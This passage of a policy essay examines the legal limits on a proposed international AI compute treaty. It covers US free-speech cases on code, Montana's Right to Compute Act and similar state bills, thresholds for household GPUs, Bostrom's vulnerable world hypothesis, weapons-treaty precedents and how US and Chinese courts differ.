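In the 1990s, the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that export rules required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges ruled that his source code was protected speech. They objected that the licensing system gave officials wide discretion and lacked firm deadlines and adequate court review.

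The ruling is a weaker precedent than people sometimes assume, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges and the government loosened its rules before any rehearing. *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from a different appeals court, still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that the government can have good reasons to regulate what code does, and it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules.

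Under *Junger*, a training cap would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. It would limit the number of operations a computer performs, whatever the developer wants to say, and people could still print, publish and discuss the code for a forbidden run. The government would have to show that the cap served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdened speech no more than necessary. A developer could cite the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling that a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper was unconstitutional, even though ink isn't speech. But that tax singled out the press, and a cap would apply to everyone.

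The proposed research ban is much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would forbid people to publish and teach particular ideas. A student who discovered a cheaper way to train chatbots would break the law by explaining it. American courts almost never let the government block a publication in advance.

The secrecy rules for nuclear weapons, which MIRI cites as a precedent, have had only one serious constitutional test. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rules were constitutional. A court might accept a ban on publishing a known recipe for superintelligence, but it would be much harder to persuade one to accept a ban on methods that merely make training cheaper.

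The list of approved training techniques falls in between. It resembles the system that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*, because an American or Chinese inspector could refuse a run without giving a reason, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. Adding deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make it easier to defend.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Some American states have tried to protect computer owners by law before anyone restricts them. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects a right to own and use computing resources "for lawful purposes" from state and local government restrictions. It bases this right on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is close to the strictest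 test American courts use.

The Act covers nearly everything that computes, including hardware, software and algorithms, and it counts permits and tests as restrictions. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples:

- requiring a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure
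- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances caused by data-centre buildings

The list is open-ended, so preventing a catastrophe could also qualify. According to the Act's preamble, industry leaders think some uses of powerful computing may put public health and safety at high risk.

The bill changed before it passed, and some accounts describe an earlier version. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), written by supporters, says the law requires a mechanism for shutting down AI systems. The final bill's title shows that legislators replaced "shutdown capabilities" with a risk-management policy. They also removed the words "in public health or safety" after "compelling government interest", so governments can rely on other kinds of interest too.

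The Act is based on the same idea as the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. ALEC's sister organisation, ALEC Action, argues in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that such laws put the burden of proof on the government and keep it focused on "tangible, evidence-based threats". MIRI's argument for acting before there is proof would have difficulty meeting that standard.

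Montana's right-to-compute law seems to be the only one that has passed. In New Hampshire, the House passed a bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1124*, 2026). The House had already rejected a constitutional amendment in January, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. In Ohio, a House committee approved a bill, but the full House had not passed it as of the last step recorded in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. South Carolina's bill went to committee in January 2026, and BillTrack50 (2026) records no later progress. An Idaho measure failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*. Virginia legislators also proposed one.

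Most support for right-to-compute bills comes from business groups and free-market think tanks. In Ohio, the state Chamber of Commerce, Americans for Prosperity and the Buckeye Institute testified in favour. NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies, backed New Hampshire's bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). The Alliance for the Great Lakes was the only opponent on the Ohio House of Representatives witness list, and according to the Mackinac Center, the opposing testimony was about data centres' use of water.

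Other critics think the laws are aimed at local governments. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from LSSC, a group that defends local control, says most of the bills would hold any local restriction on AI to a very high legal standard. Supporters' own statements give this view some support. In Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*, the Frontier Institute's policy director says the law will help attract investment in AI and data centres. The same wording also benefits individual owners, such as a gamer with one RTX 5090, although nobody in Montana was trying to take their graphics cards away.

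### Sixteen chips and single cards under the Montana test

If Montana alone adopted the 16-chip limit, it would almost certainly fail. No interest is more compelling than preventing human extinction, but the state would also have to show that the restriction was necessary. The limit would prevent very little, because owners could move their chips to Wyoming and keep using them there.

A national limit would be easier to defend as necessary, though the Montana test wouldn't apply to it. If a court used a similar test anyway, the government would have to explain why it wouldn't be enough to set the limit at 160 H100s, or to have owners report their chips without moving them. The government would probably struggle most to justify covering a gaming café whose machines never work together.

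Requiring a licence for each high-end card would be worse. An RTX 5090 running at half its top 16-bit speed would need about 150 years to reach MIRI's ban threshold. A licensing office would have to process about 1% of gaming PCs, none of which is dangerous alone. Licences might help officials notice someone buying 50 cards, but a rule on bulk purchases would do the same while leaving almost everyone else alone. This assessment could change if better algorithms made a single card dangerous.

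The words "for lawful purposes" could also weaken the Act. Montana could make training above 10²⁴ FLOP a crime and argue that the right no longer covers it. A court would probably resist that argument, since it would let any restriction escape the test. But a later legislature could repeal the Act or write an exception into it, so a constitutional amendment like the one New Hampshire rejected would have been stronger. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would protect owners even less in this respect, because it restricts state agencies and local governments but expressly leaves out the legislature.

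None of these laws could block a federal limit. Montana's Act says that it doesn't override federal law, and the US Constitution wouldn't allow it to. The MIRI treaty would probably need an act of Congress before it bound private owners, because it imposes duties on governments and leaves them to write the domestic rules. Once Congress had passed such an act, a studio in Montana would have to comply with it just as studios in other states would.

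States could still refuse to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't order local police to run background checks on people buying handguns. Congress probably couldn't order Montana's police to look for graphics cards either, so federal agencies would need their own inspectors. That would matter little for inspecting a few hundred data centres, but it would seriously hinder checks on homes and small offices.

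### Bostrom and the case for watching everyone

Courts ask whether a particular search or restriction is justified. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked more generally what a civilisation should do if it invents something that would let almost anyone destroy it.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and humanity has not yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, "easy nukes", people could make nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a source of electricity. A tiny fraction of the population would do it, and punishing them afterwards would be useless.

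Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce a danger that will probably devastate civilisation unless it changes how it governs itself. Civilisation might need very effective policing to stop individuals, very effective global governance to stop states, or both. To show what the policing could involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. He doesn't recommend building this system. He says that it could make tyranny easier and that whether it would be worth having depends on the danger.

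MIRI's draft would monitor concentrations of hardware and leave people's daily lives alone, which is possible because dangerous training currently needs a lot of chips. In Bostrom's example, desperate governments might try to remove all glass or metal from ordinary life, except in a few guarded places. They might treat gaming cards the same way if a single card could train a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want a research ban partly so that governments never have to decide whether to do this.

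Émile Torres, a philosopher and former supporter of the movement that Bostrom helped to inspire, argued in *Aeon* in 2021 that people who count enormous numbers of future lives can justify almost any measure, including global surveillance. The warning is fair, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on future generations, because protecting the eight billion people alive today would be reason enough to stop nuclear weapons that were easy to make.

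The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government with modern surveillance might last indefinitely. Dictatorships have often weakened when leaders died or when people could see that other countries were doing better, but a world government would have no foreign rivals to be compared with. On this view, tyranny under a world government could be as permanent as the extinction that government was meant to prevent, so a small chance of extinction doesn't automatically outweigh a larger chance of lasting tyranny.

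Caplan's objection is strong against universal surveillance but weaker against data centre inspections, which would not let officials see into most people's lives. The objection would become relevant to a chip treaty if the treaty's limits fell low enough that home computers had to be supervised.

### Centrifuges, household chemicals and GPUs

MIRI proposes safeguards against abuse, such as narrow powers and shared control, and cites precedents, mostly from weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and that countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, most of which they have verifiably destroyed. These facilities belonged to governments and industrial firms, whereas millions of individuals own GPUs.

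Some controls on dangerous materials apply to households, but they are usually light. Many smoke alarms contain a small amount of radioactive americium, and Americans need no licence to own one. In the 1990s David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, collected americium from smoke alarms and other radioactive material from household goods to try to build a reactor in his mother's shed. The authorities cleaned up the shed, and smoke alarms stayed on sale. His case supports limiting large collections more than it supports licensing each item.

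Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's 16-chip limit exempts small quantities. The convention covers triethanolamine, a common ingredient in cosmetics that can also be used to make mustard gas, but factories have to declare their production only if it exceeds 30 tonnes a year, and a person with a bottle of shampoo has nothing to report.

A government may try to apply a weapons treaty to private life. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, spread irritant chemicals on a car door, a mailbox and a doorknob to hurt her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for regulating private industry. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the law didn't cover such a local crime, because Congress hadn't clearly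 said that it should. The case suggests that a chip treaty should state its exemption for households in the text, since a prosecutor may read a broad definition literally.

The US ban on ozone-depleting substances, another of MIRI's examples, may be the best model for gaming cards. After the Montreal Protocol, an agreement to protect the ozone layer, the government stopped companies from making the chemicals. Millions of families had refrigerators that contained these chemicals, and they were allowed to keep the refrigerators until they wore out. A similar policy for GPUs would control what factories produced and leave existing cards alone. It would avoid home inspections, though gamers might have to wait a long time for an upgrade.

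In all these precedents, governments can set a threshold and mostly leave it there, because the amount needed to cause harm, such as the uranium needed for a bomb, stays roughly the same. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year, so a household exemption for chips could be safe when the treaty began and dangerous ten years later.

### Where courts can't refuse

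An American studio could challenge a search or seizure before a judge who is independent of the inspectors. A studio in China would have much less protection. The Chinese constitution guarantees freedom of speech and requires the state to pay compensation when it takes private property. But Chinese courts can't strike down laws that violate the constitution, and they operate under the leadership of the Communist Party.

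Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors would check whether a government had found and declared the chips, but not whether the owners had received a fair hearing. An official who wanted to shut down a publisher could search its office for undeclared GPUs. The vague definition of an AI chip would make this easier, because nearly any modern computer contains hardware usable for AI.

A police state can already search whomever it likes, so the treaty might add little to its legal powers. But it would give the state a register of chips and their locations, and a respectable international reason for collecting that information. The best protection is a high threshold, which works even where no judge reviews searches, because a treaty that does not require governments to register home computers gives them no excuse to do so.

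Differences between American and Chinese courts could also cause trouble between the two countries, the agreement's main members. An American owner might spend weeks contesting a warrant, while China's government could open a building to inspectors the same night. China might then suspect the United States of using its courts to hide a secret project. Negotiators would need to settle in advance how long an American judge could take and what inspectors could watch from outside the building in the meantime.
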